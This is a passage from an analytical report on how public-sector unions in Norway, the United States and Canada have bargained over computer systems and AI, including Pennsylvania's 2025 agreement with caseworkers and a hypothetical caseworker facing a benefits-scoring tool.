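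Before deciding to adopt or change a system, an agency had to analyze the likely effects on working conditions and employment as well as the technical and financial effects. Union representatives took part in this analysis. If the system then caused major changes in organization or staffing, they also took part in a second analysis of its actual effects.

The agency also had to settle a system's purpose in talks with the unions at the planning stage. It needed new talks before using the system for anything else, such as rating caseworkers with software introduced to sort applications.

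The unions won more influence over the system than protection against losing jobs to it, the opposite of what the staffing reading would predict. If a computer took over someone's work, the state had to try to retrain that person for another role. It paid for the training, which normally took place during working hours. Employees also kept their existing legal rights to a transfer, but the data rules did not forbid layoffs.

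How much that influence was worth depended on whether the contract called for negotiation or only discussion:

| Subject | The unions' right | Who decided if talks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting reorganization, including new technology that affected employees' work | Negotiation | A joint board or the ministry, as the unions chose |
| Choice of ordinary equipment | Negotiation | A joint board or the ministry, as the unions chose |
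| Choice of major capital equipment | Discussion | The employer |
| Decisions that mainly concerned the public | No negotiation | The employer |

Norway's joint board had a neutral chair and members from both sides, and unlike a Californian fact-finding panel, it could settle the matter. But it had to stay within the budget and the priorities set by politicians. In addition, an agency in 1980 only had to discuss major purchases, such as a large computer.

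### Carol Dietz in a Norwegian office

If Dietz had worked in a Norwegian benefits office in 1982 and her agency had planned to introduce the same scoring tool, the data rules would have applied, since they covered computer systems that state bodies used to plan and carry out their work.

Dietz's data steward, who would have had paid training, could have read the program's documentation and asked why the cutoff was 70. Dietz could have joined the project and pointed out that the score penalized applicants with irregular wages. They would have had much better access to information than an American union that must show a "particularized need" to get it. But the contract did not give Dietz time to review each held application or authority to release one.

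The contract fell short on coverage. Moving the cutoff from 70 to 80 would change Dietz's workload, so her union could call it a question of working conditions. The agency could reply that the cutoff mainly concerned the public because it determined which families waited for their money. The contract classed decisions that mainly concerned the public as political, along with those that carried out laws or elected leaders' priorities. If the two sides disagreed over whether a matter was political, the ministry decided. The union could not take that ruling to the Labour Court, although the court heard other disputes over the contract's meaning.

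The parties made this exclusion because they wanted the contract to leave the rights of political democracy untouched, a respectable reason much like the one American public employers give. The unions could still comment on matters closed to negotiation and insist that their comments accompany the file up to the ministry. The contract also listed good relations with the public among its aims. An applicant could therefore benefit from what a caseworker said in a design meeting, but neither of them could enforce anything if the agency ignored the caseworker's comments.

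The next version, Statstjenestemannskartellet's *Hovedavtale for arbeidstakere i staten* (1987), published by a federation of state employees' unions, extended the data rules to pilot projects and to the linking of previously separate systems. It also required agencies to inform stewards of their overall computing plans, so that the stewards could judge the combined effect. But agencies now had to negotiate only over technology that had a substantial effect on employees' work, whereas in 1980 any effect had been enough. Ordinary PCs that were not part of a fixed system fell under the rules for equipment.

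The 1987 text also kept the exclusion for decisions that mainly concerned the public, but it made a concession when such a decision substantially affected someone's work. The agency then had to keep the stewards informed, and the unions could usually negotiate or discuss how to carry out the decision. They could not negotiate the method if it was political or might influence the political part of the decision. In Dietz's case, the union might have secured training on the new cutoff without being able to discuss the cutoff itself.

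### Did the Norwegian rules work?

Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that Norway introduced computers mostly without conflict between employers and employees in the 1970s and 1980s. They give much of the credit to union involvement and the 1977 law. Elgsaas was hardly neutral, having sat on the steering committee of the metalworkers' project and later on the Labour Party's data committee. The lack of conflict is also ambiguous, since stewards may have fixed problems early or may have seldom challenged anything.

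The closest thing to a test in Elgsaas and Hegna's history is Infotrygd, a new information system for the National Insurance Administration. The agency wanted to connect its local offices to IBM computers. The government's rationalization directorate wanted Norwegian machines, and the council it ran showed the agency's plans to the manufacturer Norsk Data without telling the agency. After a long dispute, 40% of the offices were to use IBM-based centers and 60% Norsk Data machines. The agency then had to maintain a large body of benefit rules on two systems, which Elgsaas and Hegna call very costly and unsuitable.

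The state's first data agreement was already in force when the agency proposed a trial of Infotrygd in 1976. But the account of the dispute is about officials and suppliers. It mentions no claimants, and no caseworker or data steward who objected to the design. In those years, Norwegian unions, like the political parties, wanted the state to buy Norwegian computers. That was a reasonable concern for a labor movement, but it had little to do with whether people received the right benefits.

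The general approach has lasted. LO and Virke's *Hovedavtalen LO Virke 2022-2025* (2023), a private-sector contract, still has a framework agreement on computer systems attached. The state agreement for 2023–2025, published in English as NITO's *The main agreement for the state 2023*, gives government employees real co-determination "in matters relating to the work situation".

### Notice, retraining and crew sizes in the United States

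American unions had no comparable national framework and bargained contract by contract. Kresge's *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (2020) reviews examples going back to the 1940s, from both private and public employers. Some early clauses let a union block new machinery altogether. The most common right over the decision to adopt technology was advance notice, which is much weaker. The longest notice period Kresge mentions is 165 days, which hotel workers won from Marriott.

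Several of the government contracts she cites set up joint committees, whose usefulness for oversight was limited by the questions they were given. One contract, for members of the National Association of Government Employees, created a Committee for Technological Change and Automation to discuss job transitions, training, career ladders, and health and safety. That committee could hear that a system was making mistakes, but its listed subjects were all about staff. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the contract called for a committee to look for cost savings and efficiency improvements.

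Other clauses offered employees retraining, transfers, protected pay or severance once the equipment arrived, and some forbade layoffs. Kresge cites the American Postal Workers Union's 2015 contract among those that give covered employees a claim on new work created by technology. Such a claim keeps work in the union, but it does not give a postal clerk any say over how a sorting system handles the mail.

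A few clauses covered the technology itself. Some contracts allowed a trial period and made the final decision depend on the results of a study. In reports from the education union NEA, Kresge also found contracts that required employees' involvement in selecting technology or even let employees decide whether to adopt it. These terms were close to what Norway's state employees had, and sometimes gave employees more say over adoption. A federal union would have trouble getting the same terms today under the FLRA's rules on procedures.

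Two older restrictions resemble later promises of human oversight. Some contracts required a minimum number of workers to operate a machine, usually for safety. Others barred managers from disciplining employees over how they operated new technology. The staffing minimum has the same weakness as a bare human-in-the-loop clause, because it keeps a person beside the machine whether or not that person can notice a fault. The limit on discipline could have given Dietz some protection for releasing applications, if the contract also let her release them.

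Kresge's review catalogs what unions negotiated but seldom reports how a clause worked in practice, so it cannot show how often employers gave the promised notice on time or how often a committee changed a purchase. Its three parts show that unions bargained over the decision to adopt technology, its introduction and its use in managing the workforce, and none of the headings concerns the people an agency serves.

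### From technological change articles to AI clauses

Canadian contracts usually put these protections in a technological change article, which requires notice and talks when new equipment arrives and often protects the pay or jobs of those affected. In 2026, an Ontario arbitrator applied such an article to AI at a hospital, so unions can build on existing contract language. In its guide *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) tells local unions that there is no single AI clause and advises them to strengthen the articles they have.

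Much of that advice concerns how a contract defines a change. CUPE wants the definition to include updates to technology and changes in how an employer deploys it. A contract article written for the delivery of new machines might not apply when a vendor adds a scoring feature to software the office already uses, which is roughly how an AI assistant reached HUD's meetings. Norway's rule on new uses dealt with a similar problem in 1980. CUPE also asks for longer notice, deadlines for meetings, more training and access to arbitration.

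Its proposed impact assessments resemble the analyses required in Norway. Before introducing a system and every year afterward, the employer would have to state the system's purpose, consider whether it could achieve that purpose another way and identify the risks. The yearly review improves on the Norwegian rule, which required a later analysis only after major changes in organization or staffing.

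In its guide, CUPE asks for language that would keep humans in control of AI systems, protect employees from decisions based only on automated processing, and give employees a right to human review of an algorithm's decisions. The Norwegian data rules had no counterpart to these demands and never reserved an individual decision for a person. The first demand is broad enough to cover a system that scores applicants, although it doesn't specify who controls what. The other two protect only employees, so they would cover Dietz's evaluation but not the family whose application scored 74.

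One of CUPE's proposals might do more for that family. The guide warns that AI can discriminate against members of the public as well as workers, and it suggests adding technology to the contract's no-discrimination article. If the union suspected systemic bias, it could file a grievance, and the employer would have to stop using the system until an arbitrator found that it did not discriminate. This would be a far stronger remedy than anything in the Norwegian rules, because the tool would be off during the dispute. The article would not help with a tool that made mistakes at the same rate for every group. An employer would also probably argue that a labor contract's article protects only employees, so a union that wanted to cover applicants would be wise to name them.

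## What do today's public-sector AI clauses say, and how common are they?

CUPE's plan to stop a suspect system until an arbitrator clears it is only a proposal. Most AI terms that public employers have signed are milder and give the union notice, documents or committee seats. A few leave a judgment to the employee or protect jobs. Few cover decisions about the public, and most of those come from colleges.

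The clause types below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding for the employer. Unions also publish model language, which they recommend to their local branches but which employers have not necessarily accepted.

### Notice

A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union about a system before using it. Public Services International, the global federation of public-service unions, collects contract clauses in its *Digital Bargaining Hub*. One notice clause there, which CUPE has signed in various years, covers cameras and GPS tracking. Before installing or moving such equipment, the employer "shall advise the Union and, if requested, shall discuss the matter". The union may recommend where the equipment goes, but the employer decides. The clause covers devices that monitor a workplace, so it would not help Dietz's union with a tool that scores applications.

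Oregon's 2025–2027 contract with SEIU Local 503, which represents state employees, seems to reach further. The union's announcement, *State Contract Ratified!*, lists "improved notification rights around new technology use by the state" among its gains. A right to notice of any new technology could cover a scoring tool. That notice would give the union a chance to demand bargaining before the state introduced the tool, but no say over how the tool affected applicants.

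### Information

An information clause lets the union find out how a system works. A toolkit from AFT (2026), a national teachers' union, quotes a broad one that Heartland Community College in Illinois accepted in a May 2025 letter of agreement with its faculty union. When a joint committee asks, the college must "disclose all relevant information, including vendor contracts". It must also disclose a tool's intended functions, its data collection and its potential impact on faculty roles or student learning. The committee doesn't have to show a "particularized need" for the information, as a federal union does.

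The committee reviews AI used "in teaching, learning, grading, assessment, or academic integrity". The letter therefore covers some public-facing decisions, such as students' grades and accusations of cheating. According to the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI*, the committee also monitors AI's effect on student equity. If the college's software kept flagging honest essays by students writing in a second language, the committee could ask for the vendor's documents and formally recommend that the college drop the software, but the college could refuse.

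### Joint committees

The National Center also identified negotiated AI terms at five four-year institutions, all public except Brown University. All five rely on labor-management committees. Oregon State University's 2024–2029 contract creates a committee of at least six members, with equal numbers from each side, and says members should know something about generative AI. The committee must meet once a year unless the parties agree otherwise, which is slow for software that vendors update often. It covers generative AI "as it relates to faculty working conditions", so a professor worried about an unfair grading tool would have to present the concern as a working-conditions problem.

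The City University of New York (CUNY) and its faculty union took a similar approach in their 2023–2027 agreement. They expanded the list of topics for an existing committee on educational technology, including training on AI. Here too, the committee discusses technology as it relates to the staff's terms of employment.

Negotiators often send a new and complicated issue to a committee when it might hold up the rest of a contract, or when the employer has no duty to bargain over it, according to the National Center. But the center warns that a union can end up waiving its right to bargain over new technology this way. If the contract sends AI to a committee, the employer may later argue that the union accepted discussion in place of negotiation. Oregon State's letter guards against this by preserving the union's right to impact bargaining.

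The right to arbitration can add little when the underlying promise is weak, as at Miami University, a public university in Ohio. Its 2025 memorandum with the Faculty Alliance of Miami commits the parties to discuss concerns about AI in a committee, and the union can take violations to arbitration. But the university "may also consider guidelines proposed by the Labor-Management Committee", which means it doesn't have to. An arbitrator could order the university to hold the discussion, but would have trouble ordering it to adopt the guidelines.

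### Sole-basis clauses

A sole-basis clause bars the employer from basing a decision on AI output alone. CUPE recommends one for decisions about employees. The usual weakness is the word "alone" or its equivalent. If Dietz's supervisor glances at her release count and signs a low rating, a person has taken part in the decision, and the county can say it has complied with the clause.

A South Korean clause in the *Digital Bargaining Hub*, signed with the Korean Public Service and Transport Workers' Union, avoids this problem by barring the employer from using records from surveillance equipment in performance assessments or as grounds for discipline. The clause covers software that records how employees do their work. Dietz could use a similar clause to challenge the use of her release count, if an arbitrator agreed that a counter inside a benefits tool was surveillance. CUPE's model language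 also bans using digital workplace data for discipline.

AFGE asks for less in its model language for federal workers. An agency could use AI-augmented evidence against an employee but would have to disclose this before proposing discipline. The employee could then challenge the evidence, if someone could explain how the system produced it.

Employers sometimes make such promises without a contract. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees* is meant to give unions ample time to review generative AI that will significantly affect pay, hours or working conditions. It also calls for human review of AI output that agencies use for "employment-related decisions". Because the employer issued the directive on its own, a union may be unable to file a grievance when an agency ignores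 it.

All these terms concern decisions about workers. A union could write a sole-basis clause for benefit denials, but it would have the same weakness. If a caseworker clicked "approve" on 200 automated rejections, each would formally count as a human decision.

### Human-in-the-loop clauses

Under the CUNY agreement, the instructor of record for every course, online or in a classroom, "will be in an Instructional Staff title". The clause doesn't mention AI, but it prevents the university from offering a course taught only by software. This protects students as well as faculty jobs, although students have no part in enforcing it.

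The clause doesn't govern what the instructor does. She could have 150 students and let a program grade all their essays without violating it. The clause gives every course a responsible human without giving her time to read the work, which fits the staffing interpretation fairly well. It probably does a little of both.

European employers and unions adopted a broader principle in their 2020 framework agreement on digitalization, which is also in the *Digital Bargaining Hub*. It provides that AI systems "should follow the human in control principle" and calls for effective oversight and checks against erroneous output. It also recommends assessing the risks of confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue, which can lead a reviewer to approve a bad result. Few of the other texts address the reviewer's state of mind.

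Under the framework, when an employer uses AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, an affected worker can request human intervention and contest the decision. The framework's general principle also covers people refused a benefit, but it gives them no corresponding right. Pennsylvania's terms for its caseworkers do promise a human in the loop in benefits work, and human oversight has also come up in bargaining in San José.

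### Override rights

The 2025–2029 agreement for librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan has one of the clearest signed statements of professional discretion over AI. The appropriate use of AI to assist with their work is "at the discretion of the Employees", based on their independent professional judgment. For example, a librarian could reject a catalog entry that an AI tool had drafted, or decline to use the tool for that task.

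The clause would be an imperfect fit for Dietz's office. She could argue that the score assists her, so she may disregard it. The county could answer that the tool doesn't assist her, because it places the hold before she opens the application. An override clause for benefits work would need to name the results an employee may change, such as a hold, a rejection or a priority ranking.

It would also need to protect Dietz afterward. CUPE has signed a clause that does this for electronic monitoring. The clause requires employees' written consent, which they can withdraw at any time, and promises "no reprisal against any member of the bargaining unit" who refuses. Combining that promise with the Michigan librarians' discretion would come close to a full override right. Dietz could release an application, and her supervisor could not mark her down for it.

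### Audit and suspension

The South Korean clause also requires the employer to remove surveillance equipment immediately and notify the union if it installed the equipment without the union's consent or kept it past the agreed period. This remedy is strong, but it applies only when the employer breaks these rules, and the clause does not make inaccuracy a reason for removal.

Unions' model contract language deals more directly with errors. CUPE's proposal is triggered by suspected bias, and AFT's model contract includes a right to audit generative AI systems.

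An auditor with the case records could work out how often a tool makes mistakes and whom they affect, which no individual employee can do. Dietz sees one application at a time and may notice that several holds look odd, but she can't tell whether the tool wrongly holds 5% of applications or 40%, or whether the rate is higher for people with irregular wages. A union that wanted an audit to help applicants would need it to check how accurately the tool handles their cases, because the same tool could do well in an audit that covered only workload and privacy.

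### Bans on replacement

A ban on replacement prevents the employer from using AI to eliminate jobs. In a 2026 memorandum with University Professionals of Illinois, Eastern Illinois University promised to use generative AI "to support Employees' expertise, not replace it". It also agreed that no union-represented position "shall be eliminated through layoffs" as a direct result of using the technology.

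This ban is a substantial concession, especially since many public employers can refuse even to discuss one. But the university could still leave a position empty after a retirement, or blame a layoff on its budget and deny that it was a "direct result" of AI. The wording is also weaker for reductions in an employee's appointment level, which "should" not happen, than for layoffs, which "shall" not. An employer could argue that "should" expresses only an aim.

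AFGE's model language addresses the question earlier, during purchasing. Before contracting for a service that includes AI, an agency would have to determine in writing that the service includes no work that union-represented employees do or were the last to do, and the union could see that determination. The language would not require anyone to check whether the service was accurate, so if a federal agency wanted to buy a tool like Dietz's, the tool's quality would not affect whether it passed.

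A ban on replacing workers with AI has some value for oversight, because an agency needs staff who know the rules to review cases. But the ban doesn't give those staff information about the system or power over its results.

### Two agreements for benefits workers

Most of the signed terms above apply to faculty, librarians or workers under surveillance. SEIU Local 503's Oregon contract covers work closer to Dietz's. The union bargains for staff at the state's human services, health and employment agencies, as the State of Oregon's *Union Representation on Hiring Panels* (2025) shows. The union's *SEIU/DAS Bargaining 2025-2027 Tentative Agreement Summary* (2025) includes Human Services Specialists, whose work involves eligibility for public benefits.

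Oregon and a union ended contract talks on August 1, 2025, without settling their differences over AI, but they agreed to keep bargaining. The State of Oregon's *AI in the Workplace* (2025), a short letter, reopens the contract for 60 days of expedited talks, starting with the parties' first meeting that September. The talks could cover only the union's March proposal, and any resulting agreement would last until June 30, 2027.

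The letter has no rule on human review or on who decides if the 60 days pass without a deal. It is a promise to negotiate, which is a step before any of the clause types in this section. It has some value because a union that signs a two-year contract without such a letter may have to wait for the next round of bargaining. It also shows that both sides found AI hard enough to agree on that they preferred to settle pay, remote work and a new payroll system first.

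AFSCME, which bargains with Oregon separately, had proposed its own letter that spring. According to the State of Oregon's *2025-2027 AFSCME and SEIU Central Table Bargaining Updates* (2025), the proposal defined AI, protected employees who used it, set terms for the employer's use and gave the union rights to information. These were the union's requests, not signed terms.

The second example, from Santa Clara County, California, concerns CalSAWS, the computer system that California counties use to manage public benefits, so it is not strictly an AI clause. SEIU Local 521's *DEBS Side Letter Agreement to 2023 2026 SEIU MOA* (2023) sets up an innovation committee to which the union appoints ten eligibility workers, five who handle intake and five who handle continuing cases. Members get paid release time to attend, and they may change the makeup of the committee's working groups if that would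 serve the project better.

SEIU Local 521 reports that this committee created workflows, goals and benchmarks for a trial, with staff volunteers, of a new way to divide eligibility work. The stated aim is to make workloads more sustainable and efficient and to improve life for workers and clients. If CalSAWS acquired a tool like Dietz's, the county would already have a group that knows how applications go wrong. But the group's remit would still be how work is organized, and it would have no stated right to inspect or stop the tool.

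### How the clauses compare with the five conditions

The table shows what each clause type contributes by itself. The last column gives the most a union could plausibly expect to win in binding arbitration, assuming the contract allows it.

| Clause | Coverage of public-facing decisions | Information | Authority | Capacity | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | If the definition of technology includes the tool | That a tool is coming | None | None | Proper notice, perhaps a delay |
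| Information | Any tool the clause names | Strong | None | None | Documents |
| Joint committee | Sometimes, as at Heartland | Varies | Usually advice only | Sometimes paid time for meetings | A meeting |
| Sole-basis | Usually none | None | A person must take part | None | A new decision about the employee |
| Human-in-the-loop | If the clause names the decision | None | Only if the reviewer can change the result | None | A decision by a person |
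| Override right | If the clause names the result | None | Strong | None | Removal of a penalty |
| Audit or suspension | If the scope includes the public's cases | Strong, with an audit | Can stop a whole system | Depends on who does the audit | Shutdown |
| Ban on replacement | None | None | None | Keeps staff in their jobs | Reinstatement |

No single type of clause meets all five conditions, and capacity is the one they meet least well. A union would have to secure review time through another part of the contract. Oregon's settlement offers a modest example by requiring managers to meet with employees who ask for help prioritizing their work. Dietz could use such a meeting to explain that she can't check 40 held applications in an afternoon, but her manager could still tell her to try.

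Several modest clauses could work better together in one contract. With Heartland's right to documents, the Michigan librarians' discretion, CUPE's promise of no reprisals and a limit on caseloads, Dietz would know how the tool fails and could act on it. All but the caseload limit appear in signed agreements described here, although no employer in these examples has signed them all.

### How many contracts have such clauses?

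*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, is the largest American collection of union contract provisions on workplace technology. Kresge reviewed more than 500 contracts and included provisions from over 175 of them in a searchable inventory. Because she covered technology other than AI, included private employers, and deliberately kept long-standing provisions that remain relevant, the inventory can't support the conclusion that about a third of union contracts regulate AI. It is good evidence that unions have negotiated many kinds of terms, but it can't reliably show how many workers have them.

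The best available source on how common such clauses are is a survey reported in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez and the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 American union members which of six listed contract terms on electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers their own contract contained.

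Of the respondents, 38% reported at least one such term. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how the employer would use the data, at 18%. Another 42% did not know whether their contract had any of the terms, and about 20% said it had none. So even if every reported term were real, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%.

In the appendix figures, about 18% of all members reported contracts with three or more of the terms, which is nearly half of those who reported any. Hertel-Fernandez describes such contracts as quite rare, but by these figures they are a little more common than that.

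Coverage was similar in the public and private sectors. This is somewhat discouraging for public unions, because earlier research by Hertel-Fernandez found that public-sector workers were monitored at disproportionately high rates. Coverage varied much more between unions. About 55% of SEIU members reported a term, compared with 24% at AFGE and 17% at AFSCME. The AFGE figure is based on only 47 people, and SEIU has many private-sector members, so these numbers are weak evidence of what each union has won from governments.

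Education workers were among the least likely to report a term, although most of the signed AI clauses described above come from colleges. This mismatch probably arose because the survey took place before Heartland's letter and Eastern Illinois's memorandum, and because it asked about tracking employees, whereas the college agreements mostly concern teaching, professional judgment and jobs. NEA's *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed* reports that several of the union's college branches have recently negotiated AI terms, and its source, a faculty negotiator in Kansas, expects more.

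The survey does not show these terms becoming steadily more common. Among members who remembered when their union last negotiated, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a term, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Older contract articles on technology might explain some of the difference, but members may also misremember what an old contract contains.

### Do the clauses give workers more say?

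Members who reported a term felt better informed and more influential. Hertel-Fernandez asked members to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they had meaningful input into how technology is used at their job. Those who reported a term scored 1.03 points higher on average, and 0.75 points higher after adjusting for personal characteristics, sector and union. They also scored 0.55 points higher, after the same adjustments, on understanding how tracking tools affected their job.

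These are large gaps on a five-point scale, and they suggest the clauses might do some good. Notice, explanation, access to data and a right to correct it were associated with a greater sense of influence, but a right to dispute decisions was not. This is surprising, because the right to dispute is the term most like a remedy. Perhaps few members had ever used it.

Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that the clauses cause the difference. An active local union might both win a technology clause and keep its members well informed, in which case the clause itself might have little effect. The survey gives some reason to suspect this. Members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a technology clause if their union had prepared to strike, and the same was true if it had invited members to bargaining sessions. Many public employees cannot legally strike, so their unions may lack one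 source of pressure associated with these clauses.

Self-reporting is a further problem because the same person described both the contract and the feeling of influence. A member who reads union emails may know about a clause and feel involved because of the emails, while a member who ignores them may have the same clause and answer "don't know". To tell whether the clause itself makes members feel they have influence, researchers would need to compare members' answers with the contracts and, ideally, follow a workplace before and after it adopted a clause.

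About a quarter of members said that they understood the tracking tools at work but had no influence over technology there, which Hertel-Fernandez calls the "knowledge-input gap". Of the five conditions, these workers have information but lack authority.

None of the survey's questions concerned decisions about the public. It would not have counted a term in Dietz's contract requiring a caseworker to decide every SNAP application. But she could have been counted in the 38% if the county had only promised to notify staff before tracking their releases, even though the tool would have kept holding applications.

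## What did Pennsylvania agree with its caseworkers' union, and what followed?

In March 2025, SEIU Local 668, the union for Pennsylvania's benefits caseworkers, won a signed promise that people will review the output of the state's generative AI (software that produces text, images or other new content). The union also won a joint group to discuss how the state uses the technology. The promise could help an applicant if AI drafted a mistaken notice, but it might not cover a scoring tool like the one in Dietz's office. There is no recorded case of the joint group stopping or delaying a use of AI.

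### How a ChatGPT trial led to talks

In September 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order that set principles for generative AI and created a board of state officials to oversee it. The following January, the state and OpenAI launched a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot for organizations. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*, 175 employees from 14 agencies used it over a year, mostly for writing, research and summaries. Staff were not to enter residents' personal information, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot for Commonwealth Employees*, so a caseworker could not have pasted in an application and asked whether to approve it.

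Participants used ChatGPT for about 35 minutes a day and saved about 95 minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025). These numbers come from exit surveys, and 136 of the 175 participants gave feedback, so the numbers are better evidence that people liked the tool than of how much time it saved. Some participants ran into errors when ChatGPT extracted text from a PDF. That would be a serious problem in a benefits office, where much of the evidence arrives as scanned documents.

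Steve Catanese, the president of Local 668, thought AI was another new technology that put his members' jobs at risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* reports that he asked state officials for protections. Pennsylvania law required the state only to discuss the matter, not to reach an agreement, but talks over the winter produced a deal.

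The union had outside help from Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who say in *Bargaining Victory* that they advised Catanese in the background. Afterward, the nonprofit Partnership on AI interviewed the union president and officials from the Governor's Office of Administration. Its *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* includes the union's advice to engage as soon as an employer introduces AI, even without an invitation. Another lesson is to build on existing trust between labor and management. That may be hard to copy, since a union facing a hostile employer could engage early and still achieve nothing.

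### The governor's letter and the side letter

The deal consists of two documents. One is a public letter from Shapiro, dated March 21, 2025, with eight principles for the state's workforce of nearly 80,000. The other is a side letter between the Office of Administration and Local 668. Partnership on AI calls the side letter binding and attaches it to its case study. It covers nearly 10,000 state employees, roughly half of the about 20,000 social service workers Local 668 represents.

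Miller and Conti-Cook summarize the deal as a single agreement, so some of the terms they list could be in either document or both.

| Term | Document | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A public employee is a person | Side letter | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| People oversee, review and guide generative AI output | Side letter | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| A joint labor-management group on generative AI | Both | Partnership on AI, Commonwealth of Pennsylvania |
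| The state will not adopt AI with an agenda of replacing its employees | Governor's letter | Route Fifty |
| Future pilots will include union-covered employees | Governor's letter | Route Fifty |
| Generative AI is a tool | One or both | Miller and Conti-Cook |
| People take part at every step | One or both | Miller and Conti-Cook |
| Safeguards against bias, with monitoring | One or both | Miller and Conti-Cook |
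| No end date | One or both | Miller and Conti-Cook |

Catanese told the Inquirer that defining a public employee as a person was particularly important to the union. The definition could matter in a dispute, because if a contract reserves a task for an employee, the state cannot claim that software fills the role. However, the definition does not require the state to employ any particular number of people.

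Both sides gained something from defining AI as a tool. Partnership on AI presents the definition as a way to address displacement while leaving the employer free to innovate. But tools can still replace workers, as backhoes replaced many people who dug with shovels. The definition helps the union most if the state tries to use software to do a caseworker's whole job, and much less if software lets two caseworkers do the work of three.

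Under the side letter, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs" to keep the results accurate, fair and consistent with workplace rules. This is broader than a typical sole-basis clause, which bars an employer from relying on AI alone to discipline or evaluate workers. It would also cover a notice denying someone benefits if a caseworker drafted it with AI, and a false statement in that notice would be the kind of inaccuracy the review is meant to prevent.

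The clause is weak because its verbs are ambiguous. A caseworker could reasonably argue that guiding an output includes rejecting it, but a supervisor could reply that the clause calls for review and leaves the decision to management. "Decide" or "override" would have been clearer. Miller and Conti-Cook add that people must take part at every step, not just at the end. This would be valuable in benefits work, because someone who sees only a finished recommendation may not notice that the system left out a pay stub.

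The promise to monitor for bias could help applicants more than the review of individual outputs, because discrimination often shows up only across many cases. Its value depends on who does the monitoring and whether the union sees the results. Like CUPE's proposal on discrimination, monitoring for bias would not catch a system that made the same mistakes about everyone.

Shapiro wrote in his letter that the state would adopt generative AI for efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". This promise is about motive, so the state could introduce AI to clear a backlog, leave 50 positions empty the next year and still have kept it. Eastern Illinois University's ban on layoffs resulting from AI is firmer because it concerns what happens to the jobs.

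Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* similarly concludes from Pennsylvania and two European unions that labor leaders may need more outside support to design adequate long-term protections against job loss. Asked about his own deal in 2026, Catanese said it was not "fully guaranteed forever", but that almost no other public servants in the country had as much.

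The deal has no end date, and Miller and Conti-Cook say the aim was to keep negotiating after Shapiro leaves office. This gives the side letter an advantage over an agreement that expires with the main contract, unless the side letter lets either side withdraw. The open term matters less for the governor's letter, since a successor could issue a different one.

### Which promises could the union enforce?

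The governor's letter is a statement of policy, much like Washington State's directive on generative AI. The union could cite it to explain an unclear phrase in the side letter, but would have trouble winning a grievance based on the governor's letter alone. Unless the side letter repeats the promises about replacing employees and joining future pilots, the union has no obvious remedy if the state breaks them.

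The side letter is a stronger basis for a complaint. Pennsylvania's public-sector labor law requires binding arbitration of disputes over the interpretation of a collective bargaining agreement. If the side letter counts as part of that agreement, the union has a good argument that an arbitrator should hear a dispute over human review. The state might argue that the letter is separate from the contract or has its own procedure. Calling a side letter binding does not settle the question, as California's side letters show. The Inquirer, Miller and Conti-Cook, and Partnership on AI's summary do not describe a grievance procedure or report that anyone has filed a grievance.

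An agency would plainly break its promise of review if it sent out AI-written denial notices that nobody had read. If staff approved the notices after only a glance, a violation would be harder to prove to an arbitrator, because the union would have to show that this did not count as review.

For now, the side letter seems to add little to what the state already requires. State policies call for human involvement in work produced with generative AI, and for disclosure when a customer deals directly with an AI tool. But the state reviews those policies every year and can rewrite them on its own. The side letter makes human review harder to drop, which could matter if a future administration wanted to save money on reviewers.

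Human review is reportedly in the binding document, while the promise against replacement is in the governor's letter. One would expect the reverse if the union had cared only about jobs. But human review also protects jobs, because the state needs people to do it. The Inquirer describes Catanese as wanting to keep the human-in-the-loop terms to protect workers. The same terms could protect applicants, even if no one wrote them for that purpose.

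Few other public employees could make such a claim. Local 668 recommends seeking broad agreements and extending them through impact bargaining or "patterning", in which other unions use an existing deal as a model. In August 2026, Catanese said that, as far as he knew, Pennsylvania was still the only state government that had agreed to AI protections in collective bargaining with a union. That roughly fits the Oregon case, since in its letter Oregon promised its union only further talks. However, public universities such as Eastern Illinois have signed their own terms.

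### What has the joint group done?

The side letter formally established the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group. Its members are employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, which runs the state's benefits programs. In spring 2026, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* said the group "meets regularly" but did not specify how often.

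Miller and Conti-Cook describe the group as a worker board that will oversee the introduction of generative AI. The state describes its role more modestly, as evaluating uses of AI and giving employees a greater voice. Route Fifty reports that the group takes employees' feedback and stays in touch with the Office of Administration's director of emerging technologies. It sounds more like the advisory committees common in other agreements than a body that can reject a system.

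A separate Generative AI Governing Board, which Shapiro created in 2023, directs how state agencies design, buy and deploy the technology. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists twelve members, including the governor's chief of staff, the general counsel and the chief information officer. All are state officials, and none holds a union seat. If caseworkers in the joint group thought a tool was unsafe, they would still have to persuade managers who answer to that board or to the governor.

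The state gives one example of the group's influence. In 2025, members discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and two agencies used their suggestions when changing COMPASS, the website where Pennsylvanians apply for benefits. The changes were meant to improve customer service, speed up applications and reduce the state's SNAP error rate. The state does not say which changes came from caseworkers or what it would have done without their suggestions.

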